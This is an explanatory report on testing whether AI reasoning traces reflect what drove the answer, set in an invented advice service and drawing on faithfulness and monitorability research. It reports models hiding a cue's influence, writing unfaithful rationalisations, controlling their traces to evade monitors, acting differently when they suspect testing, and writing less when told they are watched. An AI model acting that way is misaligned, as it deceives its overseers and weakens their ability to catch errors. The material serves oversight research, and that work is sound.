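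Supervisors can easily skip writing down their reasons on a busy day, but without them the manager can't tell a legal correction from a change of tone. If supervisors record the type of error each time, the manager can count how many drafts in a month left out late appeals.

The manager can also find two possible causes in the record that don't appear in the trace. The search returned section 4.1 but not section 4.2, so the model never received the rule on late appeals. It did receive the adviser's opinion that the client was out of time. Because the service kept the whole input and the model's weights, she can add the missing section or remove the opinion, then rerun the case several times with each change to see which one alters the advice.

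## Testing whether the stated reasoning reflects what drove the answer

Suppose the manager reruns the appeal case 20 times with the adviser's remark in the file and 20 times without it. The draft tells the client that she cannot appeal in 17 of the runs with the remark and in four of the runs without it. The remark evidently affects the advice, so the manager looks for it in the 17 traces. Five mention it. The other 12 discuss only dates, so a supervisor could not have discovered the remark's influence by reading them.

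Researchers generally test faithfulness by changing something, recording what happens to the answer, and comparing the result with the stated reasoning. Their four main tests need different kinds of access to the model.

| Test | What the tester changes | What she checks | What she needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted cue | Adds an irrelevant hint to the question | Whether the answer follows the hint and the trace mentions it | Answers and traces |
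| Damaged trace | Cuts the trace short or inserts a mistake | Whether the answer changes | A model whose raw trace she can edit |
| Paired questions | Asks the same thing in reverse | Whether the two answers are consistent | Answers only |
| Changed fact | Alters one fact in the case | Whether the answer changes as the explanation implies | Answers and explanations |

### Planting a cue

The tester asks the model a question, adds a cue that points to a different answer, and asks again. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) uses several cues, including a sentence claiming that a Stanford professor favours a particular option. The tester then takes the cases where the answer changed to that option and calculates the share in which the model's written reasoning mentions the professor. Researchers often call this share a faithfulness rate, but "disclosure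 rate" is more accurate because the test measures only whether the model reported one known influence.

Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023. They arranged multiple-choice options so that the right answer always had the same letter, according to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025). GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern when it led to a wrong answer, and wrote detailed reasoning for that answer without mentioning the pattern. Barez and colleagues report that accuracy fell by as much as 36%, but elsewhere they give 36% as the share of cases in which the answer changed.

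Chen and colleagues later tested six kinds of cue on two models trained to reason at length. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that when a cue changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Barez and colleagues describe a trigonometry problem to which the experimenters had added the hint "the answer is 4". The model wrote a derivation that reached 4 by inventing some arithmetic. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases in which reasoning models wrote that they saw no hint while using one.

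Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, several of them from late 2025 or early 2026, using 300 questions from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and 198 graduate-level science questions. Over 41,832 runs, the disclosure rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate also depended on the cue. The models disclosed a professor's opinion in 53.9% of cases, but a cue based on an earlier answer in only 35.5%. A service therefore can't rely on the 25% or 39% from the older study and needs a figure for its own model and the kinds of influence that occur in its files.

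If a cue changed the answer and the trace doesn't mention it, the trace has left out something that mattered. A mention proves less, because the model may refer to the professor only at the end, when it compares a finished answer with his. The test also covers only the cue the tester planted, and a model that reports professors' opinions may never report the effect of a postcode. Young cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If that pattern holds for advice, a trace may be less likely to mention a colleague's note when the note is right than when it is wrong.

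The tester also has to decide where to look for the mention. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched raw traces and visible answers separately for words linked to each cue, such as "professor" or "leaked". In 55.4% of 10,506 cases, the words appeared in the raw trace but not in the answer. They appeared in both in 32.4% of cases, in neither in 11.8%, and only in the answer in 0.5%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B used no cue words in any of its 819 answers, although 93% of its raw traces contained them.

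The exact figures are uncertain because Young's word lists include "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which a model might use for unrelated reasons. But the gap between trace and answer is large, which suggests that a service keeping only written rationales will miss most disclosures. A service with only a provider's summary can't measure the disclosure rate reliably, because the summariser may have removed some disclosures.

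### A planted-cue test on 400 past cases

The invented service could run this test on its own work. The manager takes 400 past cases and has the model draft advice for each. She then adds a note in which a colleague gives a different opinion, with no new facts or arguments, and runs the model again. In 60 of the 400 cases, the model changes its advice to match the colleague's opinion. The reasoning traces mention the note in 24 of those 60 cases, a disclosure rate of 40%.

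Some of those replies would have moved without the note, because the model's advice can vary from run to run. To estimate how many, the manager reruns the 400 cases without the note and counts the replies that still move to the colleague's view. She finds about 12, so the note changed about 48 of the 60 replies. She can't tell which 12 moved by chance. If all 12 are among the 36 traces that don't mention the note, then 24 of the 48 influenced traces mention it, and the rate rises to 50%.

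That correction assumes that the model never mentioned the note when its reply changed by chance. At the opposite extreme, all 12 chance changes are among the 24 traces that mention the note, so only 12 of the remaining 48 traces mention it, or 25%. If the model mentions the note equally often in chance changes and other changes, the rate stays at 40%. The 40% figure is based on only 60 cases, so it has a sampling error of roughly 12 percentage points either way.

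Even at 50%, the note changed 24 of the 400 replies without appearing in the trace. All 400 cases contained a note, so the manager can't assume that 6% of ordinary drafts have the same problem.

She should also check the 340 replies that didn't change. If 136 of their traces mention the note, the rate is also 40%, and a mention would not help a supervisor tell which replies the note had changed. A model can get a high disclosure rate just by mentioning every note it receives.

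Published figures for how often cues influence answers don't always allow for chance. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young counts a case as influenced if the answer matched the wrong option suggested by the cue, so the count includes any question the model would have got wrong in the same way without the cue.

### Cutting or corrupting the trace

A trace could mention every relevant fact and still not affect the answer, if the model would have given that answer anyway. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested for this with a 175-billion-parameter model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut each trace off after its first sentence, its second and so on, and asked the model for an answer each time. If the model gave the same answer with no reasoning as with the full trace, the reasoning had probably made no difference.

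The results varied so widely between tasks that a single overall figure for a model would be misleading. On three sets of school science questions, the reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time. On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, it changed the answer more than 60% of the time.

Lanham and colleagues also inserted mistakes into the model's reasoning. In one question, 30% of an imaginary people own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model originally multiplied the two figures and got 7.2%, the right answer. They changed the 24% to 20% in the written reasoning and let the model continue. It calculated 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%. The mistake affected the answer, so the model had not ignored the written steps.

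Two further checks tested other ways a trace might mislead. Replacing the trace with rows of dots brought no real gain in accuracy, as in Wei and colleagues' control experiment. Rewording the trace made little difference, so the model was probably not hiding useful information in its choice of words.

In the appeal case, the manager could change "one month ends 3 April" to "one month ends 3 May" in the trace and let the model continue. If the new draft gives the client until 3 May, the model is using the date in the trace. If it still says she cannot appeal, the date was probably not decisive, and the obvious alternative is that the adviser's remark drove the answer. The manager can run this test only because the service uses an open-weight model.

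A changed answer shows that the model used the trace, but the trace may still omit something important. The adviser's remark could have led the model to write only about the deadline, and those steps could then have led it to the wrong advice. The answer would depend on every step, even though the trace omitted the remark.

An unchanged answer is also weak evidence of unfaithfulness. A model may be able to do a sum without writing it down and still write it down accurately. Lanham and colleagues accept that reasoning which comes after the conclusion can be faithful. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that models mostly gave the same answer with and without reasoning when they already leaned strongly towards one, but that unfaithfulness was more common when the leaning was weak. If that holds more widely, a service that measures only how often the reasoning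 changes the answer could look for unfaithful traces in the wrong set of questions.

### Asking questions in pairs

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) examines whether unfaithfulness also occurs on plain factual questions, without the planted hints or edited traces used in other experiments. When asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and answered no, as it did in 198 of 200 runs. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it answered no in 126 of 200 runs, although the same reasoning gives yes. In the published example, it argued instead that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

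Each answer comes with an argument that might satisfy a reader who saw only that answer, and a reader can notice the fault only by comparing the two.

Arcuschin and colleagues applied this test to 15 models with 4,834 pairs of questions, and collected ten responses to each question. They flagged a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

1. The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
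2. Across similar questions, the model leaned towards yes or towards no by at least 5 points.
3. The question it got wrong more often was one where that lean would produce the wrong answer.

The last two conditions screen out many ordinary mistakes because they require the errors to follow a consistent pattern. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate of flagged pairs, 13.49%. The rate was 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a low limit on its reasoning. These models are from 2024 and 2025, and the figures may not apply to newer ones.

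The rates also depend on what the team chose to count. They ranged from 3.2% to 19.6% before the team improved its filter for ambiguous questions. When the team collected many more responses from the eight models with the lowest rates, an average of 76% of the flagged pairs still met the conditions, so perhaps a quarter of the flags for those models were noise.

The contradictions might also arise because changing the order of a question leads the model to recall different facts, from which it then reasons honestly. This could account for some of the flagged pairs, since in the typical model the facts changed but the argument did not in 52% of them. Arcuschin and colleagues reply that the changes were selective, and that they could partly detect the models' lean toward an answer inside the models before the reasoning began. In a further 18% of flagged pairs, only the argument changed, which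 different recall can't explain.

The invented service could ask "Is this client within the one-month limit?" and "Has the one-month limit passed for this client?" The same answer to both questions would reveal a fault, even if nobody had worked out the right answer. The questions need careful wording because some pairs only seem to be opposites. The answer to both "Can she still appeal?" and "Has her deadline passed?" may be yes, because the tribunal can accept late appeals.

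A model can pass this test and still be unfaithful. If it always follows the adviser's remark, it will answer that the client is out of time whichever way the manager asks. Arcuschin and colleagues treat consistency as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. They also expect the method to be harder to use on matters of judgement, such as the choice between a repayment plan and insolvency, because different arguments can be valid.

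Arcuschin and colleagues found a related problem in mathematics, where models reached right answers through steps that did not support them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was asked to find every whole number *n* for which a certain equation has a solution. It tried one set of values for *n* = 2, which failed, then cited a "careful examination of the constraints" and ruled out every *n* from 2 upwards. In a separate conversation, the same model judged that step invalid. In a trace about a benefit appeal, a model could likewise claim to have considered every exception when it had considered none. The researchers conclude that traces are better for finding reasons to discount an answer than for certifying that the answer is sound.

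### Changing a fact in the case

An explanation of a model's answer implies how the answer would change if the input were different. If the date on the client's letter is really why the model told her she could not appeal, a later date should change the advice, and deleting the adviser's remark should not. The manager can test this by making each change and rerunning the model.

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) automates this kind of investigation. The software collects 30 responses to each of thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations. A second model picks out surprising behaviour, proposes possible causes and tests them with 5 to 15 edits to the prompt. A full investigation costs about $1 to $2.

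In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of numbers that a short piece of code could produce. The code called its two inputs "max" and "min", although "max" did not set the maximum. Gemma made the mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigators renamed the inputs "a" and "b", it made the mistake in 1 of 30.

Most of the experiments used models with visible reasoning switched off, but Karvonen and colleagues also ran the software on Qwen3-8B with it on. One prompt asked the model to choose two programmes from a list of 14 and write a story about them. The model chose *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, every time, and the reason in its trace was the show's popularity. When the investigators moved the show to the end of the list, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses, so its position mattered far more than the trace implied.

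Another prompt asked for an alternative history in which Woodrow Wilson was a fascist dictator. The model described the real, peace-seeking Wilson in 29 of 30 responses, and in 27 of the 30 reasoning traces it didn't discuss how to portray him. When an invented name replaced Wilson's, the model gave the peace-seeking description in only three of 30 responses. These two cases are illustrations, and Karvonen and colleagues don't estimate how common such traces are.

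The researchers did test whether asking a model to explain itself afterwards is useful. They asked two Qwen models to explain their behavior, gave the explanations to other models, and had those models predict the effect of each edit. The predictions were no better than those made from the conversation alone. After the researchers trained the Qwen models to explain themselves, the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong.

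Other results are more favourable to stated reasoning. Karvonen and colleagues cite work by Mayne and colleagues in which explanations helped predict the models' decisions. The models in that study classified cases from tables of data, which is closer to a credit assessment than to a reply to a client's letter. In Karvonen and colleagues' own study, a predictor ranked a real effect above a false one 87% of the time when the conversation included a reasoning trace and 81% of the time when it didn't. The two figures come from different sets of cases, so the trace may not account for the whole difference.

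A changed-fact test can reveal only the influences that somebody thinks to test, and it can miss causes that overlap. In the appeal case, the manager suspects both the adviser's remark and the missing section on late appeals. If either is enough to produce the wrong advice, the advice will stay wrong when she corrects only one at a time, and she may wrongly conclude that neither had an effect. She therefore also has to run the case with both corrections.

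*Walk the Talk?*, which found misleading explanations on medical questions, used a version of this test. Sim and Chen found very few studies of how medical models reason, because developers usually evaluate them by accuracy on questions such as those in licensing exams. The largest experiments on planted cues and paired questions also use short questions with fixed answers. The rates they report are a poor guide to how a model handles a client's letter, a colleague's note and three pages of rules, so a service has good reason to run the tests on its own cases.

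### Whether a silent trace is unfaithful

Barez and colleagues argue that chain-of-thought is not enough to explain a model's behaviour. They require the stated steps to be sound, the conclusion to depend on those steps, and the steps to disclose all the relevant causes. A trace fails the second requirement if its steps could be reversed without changing the answer, and the third if it omits a decisive cue.

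Barez and colleagues also cite traces that could not have produced their answers. In one example, a model wrongly calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 in the next step without comment. Following the written steps would give a different result, so the model must have done some of the work outside the trace. They still value chain-of-thought as a way of communicating, but they want causal tests before anyone treats it as an explanation.

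Zaman and Srivastava argue that a trace's failure to mention a cue doesn't prove the trace unfaithful, though they don't claim that all traces are faithful. A model performs a great many operations at once, so any account of them in sentences has to leave some out. A trace that omits a cue may therefore be incomplete but accurate in the steps it does include.

Their first argument is that other tests give different results from the planted-cue test. They gave three small models three kinds of cue, and at least 80% of the traces did not mention a cue that had changed the answer. They then replaced each of these traces with three dots. In many settings this changed more than 20% of the answers, and in one it changed 60%, so some of those traces had affected the answer. In another test, they trained the model to forget one reasoning step at a time. For one of the models, in at least half of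 the traces they could test that did not mention the cue, forgetting a single step changed the answer.

The second argument relies on repeated sampling. Zaman and Srivastava collected 128 responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one in a group of 16 would mention the cue. When the cue was a professor's opinion, the chance reached almost 90% with one model and stayed below 50% with the other two. When it was a hidden label or a pattern of black squares, sampling more responses hardly raised the chance. Zaman and Srivastava infer that models can often report a professor's influence even when a given trace omits it.

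This argument is weaker than it looks, because the chance of at least one mention cannot fall as the number of attempts grows. A model that mentions the cue in 10% of its traces has about an 81% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. The flat results for hidden cues could mean that the chance per attempt is close to zero. A supervisor reads one trace for each draft, so the relevant figure for her is the 10%.

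The third argument is the strongest. Zaman and Srivastava separate a cue's total influence into a direct effect and an effect that passes through the trace. Let *p*(file, trace) be the probability that the model gives the cued answer when it has that file and that trace. The two effects are:

- direct effect = *p*(file with cue, original trace) − *p*(original file, original trace)
- indirect effect = *p*(original file, trace written with the cue) − *p*(original file, original trace)

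The following figures for the appeal case are invented. With the original file and trace, which lack the adviser's remark, the model tells the client 20% of the time that she cannot appeal. If the manager adds the remark to the file but keeps the original trace, the rate rises to 35%, a direct effect of 15 points. If the manager instead keeps the original file but substitutes a trace that the model wrote after reading the remark, the rate rises to 60%, an indirect effect of 40 points. Most of the remark's influence therefore comes through the substituted trace, even though that trace discusses only dates.

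Zaman and Srivastava found that the professor's opinion affected answers indirectly, through the traces, in all three small models and on all three sets of questions, even though the traces did not mention him. Results for larger models were less consistent. When the cue was a hidden label, the trace from one reasoning model, Qwen-3-32B, made the cued answer less likely.

The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Barez and colleagues do not require a trace to match the internal computation step for step, and Zaman and Srivastava also recommend causal tests. They mainly disagree about whether a trace must disclose every important cause to count as faithful. The right test seems to be how much the omitted cause affected the advice. If the model would have given much the same advice without the remark, a trace that omits it can fairly be called incomplete. If the remark determined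 the advice, a trace that omits it does not reflect what produced the answer, even if every step in the trace had some effect.

The distinction matters much less to a supervisor reviewing the appeal draft than to an engineer, who may be able to get a fuller trace from a model that already relies on its written steps. The supervisor needs to know about the remark, and she gets no warning if the trace passes on the remark's influence without mentioning it.

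### How the choice of measure changes the verdict

Researchers who count mentions can still get different results if they detect them differently. Young applied three detection methods to the same 10,276 cases, and the overall disclosure rates differed by as much as 12.9 percentage points. For cues such as a professor's opinion, two of the methods agreed barely more often than chance would predict.

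The choice of method can reverse how cues rank by disclosure. The professor's opinion had one of the lowest disclosure rates when a language model judged the full traces, but it was the cue that models mentioned most openly when Young searched for keywords. The keywords appeared in both the trace and the answer in 58.8% of cases, and in neither in only 2.4%. This may be because a keyword search counts any reference to the professor, while a judge may look for signs that his opinion influenced the answer.

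Automated judges also make mistakes that a single accuracy figure can hide. Zaman and Srivastava's judge agreed with their own reading 80% of the time, but it found only 31% of the traces that mentioned the cue, and only 36% of the traces it flagged actually mentioned it. Agreement can be high despite these errors when few traces mention the cue, because the judge is right about most of the traces that don't. Zaman and Srivastava repeated their comparisons on traces that contained none of the cue's words and reached the same conclusions. A service that uses an automated judge should also have someone read a sample of the traces.

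The 60 replies that moved in the invented test could produce any of these results:

| What the manager counts | Result (invented) |
|---|---|
| Written rationales that mention the note | 7 of 60 (12%) |
| Raw traces that mention the note, according to a human reader | 24 of 60 (40%) |
| Raw traces that contain the word "colleague" | 33 of 60 (55%) |
| Replies that change when she removes the trace | 39 of 60 (65%) |
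| Cases where at least one of 16 reruns mentions the note | 54 of 60 (90%) |

She could call any of these percentages the model's faithfulness, so she should report what she counted along with the number. The 40% figure is the most useful for supervisors who read one raw trace per draft. If they see only the written rationale, the 12% figure applies to their work.

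## Judging how much weight the reasoning can bear for a given task and model

The manager's 40% disclosure rate averages very different cases, so it is a poor guide to any one draft. A model can answer some questions just as well without writing any steps. When it needs the steps, they usually give a reviewer better evidence.

### Why a model needs its trace for some questions

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass the text through a fixed number of layers of calculation to produce each token. A problem that takes more successive steps than the layers can perform can't be solved in one pass, but the model can write an intermediate result into the text and use it in later passes. Korbak (2025) argues in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* that transformers therefore have to write out their reasoning on difficult tasks.

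A model can probably work out that one month from 3 March is 3 April with or without a trace, because this takes a single easy step. But to write a repayment plan for a client with seven debts, it has to add up the debts, work out what the client can spare and divide that amount among the lenders. If it writes a wrong subtotal in the trace, it will probably use that subtotal in the plan, so a supervisor who finds the mistake has probably found an error that affected the advice.

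Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, measured how this dependence changes with difficulty. They call a trace load-bearing if its steps constrain the answer, and decorative if they don't. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three written steps. They altered one step a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, deleted everything after it, and let the model continue. In the maths word problems from GSM8K, they changed a number or an arithmetic sign. In other questions, they inserted a misleading sentence, such as a confident claim that a wrong option was right.

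The model could then follow the mistake to a wrong answer, point it out and correct it, or reach the right answer without mentioning it. The table shows the share of altered traces that ended in a wrong answer, with the model's ordinary accuracy in brackets. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Questions | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
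| GSM8K | 3.9% (86.5%) | 12.4% (55.3%) | 5.1% (38.5%) |
| MMLU | 22.3% (74.8%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 2.7% (52.4%) |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 40.9% (57.9%) | 65.5% (40.1%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

Gemma and Llama followed the inserted mistake more often on questions that were harder for them. The Gemma figures come from 21,238 altered traces, but comparing the tasks is risky because only GSM8K had altered numbers. Jia and Mu therefore tested the missing combinations. Misleading sentences on GSM8K produced wrong answers 6.5% of the time, while altered numbers in multistep arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard did so 64.5% of the time. The MMLU subjects, which all share one format, ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for global facts.

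In a statistical model of 28,584 altered traces, difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the explained variation and the type of mistake for 0.8%. But the type of mistake sometimes mattered more than those percentages suggest. On the multistep arithmetic, misleading sentences led to wrong answers only 18.6% of the time, far less often than altered numbers did.

The gap between easy and hard questions may also be smaller than it appears in the table. Two people read a random sample of Gemma's results and put the rate for BIG-Bench Hard at 24%, compared with 44% from the automatic labels. Their rates for MMLU and GSM8K were 15% and 0%, so the three benchmarks stayed in the same order.

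DeepSeek, which was trained specifically to reason, followed the mistake far less often than the other two models on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard. Jia and Mu suggest that this training taught it to check its own steps. With altered traces, DeepSeek did better on MMLU than on GSM8K, while Gemma and Llama did better on GSM8K. This still fits the link with difficulty, because MMLU was easier for DeepSeek, but selecting longer traces may have distorted its mix of MMLU questions. All three models are small, so the same rates may not apply to a model many times larger.

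"Decorative" may also overstate what the experiment found. The researchers altered one step at a time, so a model may have worked out that step again from the question and still used the others. Jia and Mu acknowledge that a decorative trace may still be faithful.

### Easy questions in an advice service

Many clients ask how long they have to appeal. If the rule appeared often in a model's training data, the model may answer "one month" regardless of the reasoning it writes first. Its trace might cite the right rule and count the days correctly without having affected the answer. In that case, a careful-looking trace is not a good reason for a supervisor to approve the draft. She would do better to look up the time limit, which takes less time than reading the trace.

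Staff can't identify these cases by asking which ones they find easy, because Jia and Mu define difficulty by how often the particular model gets the answer right. An adviser may find a question about late appeals easy because she knows the rule by heart, even though the model usually gets it wrong.

Jia and Mu worry that, on hard questions, a model will follow a wrong step to its conclusion before any monitor can intervene. That is a serious problem for an AI agent that acts while it reasons, but less so for the invented service, where a supervisor can read the whole trace before the client receives anything.

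The service has more reason to worry about the source of wrong steps. The altered steps in the experiment stand in for text that a model receives from elsewhere, such as a retrieved document. If the search returns last year's benefit rates, the model may be more likely to use them without question in a case it finds difficult. Earlier mistakes also did more damage, partly because more steps followed them. Mistakes a quarter of the way through the reasoning led to wrong answers 33.5% of the time, compared with 22.5% for those three quarters of the way through. A supervisor short of time should therefore start with the facts and rules at the top of the trace.

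### What a supervisor can check when faithfulness is unknown

A supervisor can look for errors in a trace without knowing whether the model used it. Suppose a client asks whether a lender can still take her to court over a credit card debt. Under this example's invented rules, the lender has six years to sue, counted from her last payment or from the last letter in which she admitted owing the money. The model writes this trace: "Last payment June 2019; six years ended June 2025; her 2022 letter was not a payment; too late for court; lender must stop contacting her."

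| Type of error | In the trace | What the supervisor checks it against |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | Last payment was in June 2019 | Bank statement, which shows a payment in June 2020 |
| Rule | The 2022 letter makes no difference | Debt guide, which restarts the six years from such a letter |
| Logic | Too late for court, so the lender must stop contacting her | The guide again, which treats these as separate questions |

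The error about the rule matters most, because the client's letter gives the lender until 2028. The supervisor might have missed the letter if she had read only a draft saying the debt was too old. She finds it by reading the trace, even if the model would have given the same advice without writing out its reasoning.

Her check is much better at finding faults than at ruling them out. Suppose the service produces 1,000 drafts a week, 100 of them wrong, and the trace has a visible error in 60 of the wrong drafts and 90 of the right ones. Then 60 of the 150 drafts with a visible error are wrong, or 40%, which is four times the overall rate of 10%. Of the 850 drafts without a visible error, 40 are still wrong, or about 4.7%.

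Those 90 false alarms are what one would expect if some answers don't depend on their traces. A model can write a wrong date in its trace and still give the right deadline in its answer. The supervisor should therefore treat an error in the trace as a reason to check the advice, and change the reply only if the advice itself is wrong.

These figures assume that she recognises every visible error, which Li and colleagues' jury of models usually failed to do. Content checks work best when the trace names a fact or rule that someone can look up.

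### How the developer's choices change the evidence

Two equally accurate models can give a reviewer very different evidence. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) reports an OpenAI study of how monitorability is affected by pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text), architecture, reinforcement learning and training data generated by other models. The study measures monitorability indirectly, by testing how well a model reasons without a trace and how well it can control what it writes in the trace. High scores on either test suggest that the model is harder to monitor.

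Models were better at reasoning without a trace if pretraining had given them lower perplexity, meaning they predicted text more accurately. Some architectural changes also improved this ability. Developers generally want lower perplexity because it tends to make a model more capable, so ordinary progress may also reduce the evidence that traces provide.

Together with the results on difficulty, this suggests that an update could turn hard cases into easy ones. The service would get more accurate drafts, but fewer of the traces would affect them. Neither study tested this in advice work, and Pachocki describes both measures as imperfect, but they still suggest that models become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

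A move to "latent space" reasoning, a more drastic change of architecture, could remove the trace altogether, because the model would carry its intermediate results forward as numbers instead of words. Korbak lists this move among the threats to monitoring.

Pachocki says that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can both increase a model's control over its trace. But OpenAI's earlier study, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, found that one small model's control fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning on maths. A service therefore can't predict how control will change just from knowing that a developer used reinforcement learning.

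That earlier study gave 13 models instructions such as avoiding a certain word in the trace, and the models complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Financial Express reported in *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, complied in 60.9% of cases where the trace was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) classes this test under adversarial conditions, where a model might evade its monitors. A debt adviser's model has no obvious reason to do that, but the service may accidentally cause a similar problem. If its standing instructions say "never tell the client you are unsure", a model with good control over its trace might leave its doubts out of both the trace and the reply. The service should state that such instructions apply only to the reply, then check whether doubts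 still appear in the trace.

A model that behaves better doesn't necessarily provide reasoning that is better evidence. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra produced about half as many serious warnings of misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Financial Express. But when researchers told Astra that somebody was monitoring its reasoning, it sometimes wrote much less reasoning.

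Developers can also make a trace less reliable by rewarding how it looks. If a scoring system gives higher scores to tidy, confident steps, the model learns to write such steps whether or not it used them. The Frontier Model Forum points out that developers may still have good reasons to train the trace. Process supervision, which scores individual steps, could make the model safer overall even if it makes the trace less useful for monitoring.

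Training can work in the other direction too. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra stage that rewards traces for being informative about the model's own output. They measure this by mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

*I*(trace; answer) = *H*(answer) − *H*(answer | trace)

Here *H* stands for uncertainty. If a model answers yes and no equally often, *H*(answer) is one bit. If the trace always lets a reader predict the answer, the remaining uncertainty is zero and the mutual information is one bit. The method needs no human labels and no monitor, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy a particular monitor.

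Bakker and Anwar tried it on three models whose traces had become harder to monitor because of other training, and monitorability improved in all three. But a trace can predict an answer without showing what caused it. In the appeal case, the trace predicts the advice perfectly because it ends with "cannot appeal", yet it doesn't include the adviser's remark.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) follows a report in May that warned of this trend. Taylor and colleagues found that some of the properties that monitoring depends on were weakening faster than they had expected. AISI tests the newest models before release, mainly with agents in mind, so the findings may not apply to an older open-weight model that drafts letters. AISI also cautions in its technical primer that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits poorly understood.

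A trace can even make a machine reviewer worse. In one AISI simulation, GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records in which GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. The reviewer missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full trace, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). OpenAI didn't publish the number of records or explain the difference, so the result may be specific to that test, but it is a good reason not to assume that showing a reviewer more reasoning always helps.

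A service can influence how easy the reasoning is to monitor through its choice of model and settings. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that longer traces were typically easier to monitor, and that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one and be easier to monitor, though it needs more computing power. The paper's score multiplies the share of problem cases that the monitor flags by the share of sound cases that it passes, so a monitor that approves everything scores zero. But the monitor in the main results was GPT-5 Thinking, which can read a long trace far faster than a supervisor with forty drafts to review.

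### Sorting cases, testing each group and testing again

The manager can start with past cases where specialists have agreed on the right advice. She runs the current model ten times on each case and sorts the cases by how often its advice is right. She can't use agreement between the runs instead, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

She should also give the model each file exactly as it would arrive in ordinary work. In the appeal case, the adviser's remark cut the model's right answers from 16 of 20 runs to 3, so the same legal question belongs in either the middle group or the hardest one, depending on what a colleague added to the file.

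For each group, she measures how often a planted cue goes unmentioned and how often altering a step changes the answer. She can't edit a closed model's trace, but she may be able to compare its answers with reasoning switched on and off. She also has specialists check a sample of traces for visible errors. With 100 cases in a group, a rate of 40% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so small differences between groups could be due to chance.

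The test cases should look like real ones, because a model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently than it would in real use. Exame reports that OpenAI studied how often six models wrote that they might be in an evaluation. The models did so in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of episodes from real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

The invented results below are for the service's weekly drafts, divided into three groups. The last two columns give the share of drafts that are wrong, depending on whether the trace contains a visible error.

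| Group | Drafts | Wrong | Altered step changes the answer | Wrong if the trace has a visible error | Wrong if it has none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy for the model | 600 | 18 (3%) | 5% | 4 of 40 (10%) | 14 of 560 (2.5%) |
| Middling | 300 | 42 (14%) | 25% | 26 of 62 (42%) | 16 of 238 (7%) |
| Hard for the model | 100 | 40 (40%) | 55% | 30 of 48 (63%) | 10 of 52 (19%) |

In the easy group, a clean trace lowers the chance of an error only from 3% to 2.5%, so supervisors gain almost nothing by reading it. They should spend that time comparing the draft with the rulebook. In the hard group, a clean trace halves the chance of an error to 19%. That makes the trace worth reading, but 19% is still far too high to approve a draft just because its trace is clean.

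The service has to repeat the tests whenever the model changes. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading trace monitoring in some tests. Changing the reasoning effort, standing instructions or search system could also alter the results. The manager should rerun the same cases and sort them by difficulty again, since some that were hard for the old model may be easy for the new one. The manager should also add recent cases that reflect new rules.

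She should then compare how often the traces reveal errors, as well as accuracy. Suppose an update halves the number of wrong drafts from 100 to 50 a week, but the share of those drafts with a visible error in the trace falls from 60% to 20%. Both models then produce 40 wrong drafts a week with no visible error in the trace. The update is still worth having because fewer drafts are wrong, but supervisors who rely on traces will miss as many errors as before. They need to spend less time on the traces and more on the clients' files.

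## How reviewers respond when they are shown the reasoning

Reading the reasoning behind a draft may help a supervisor spot an error she would otherwise have missed, or it may convince her to approve a draft she would otherwise have checked. Researchers have seen both reactions. Because most drafts are correct, a service can let more errors through even as its overall accuracy improves.

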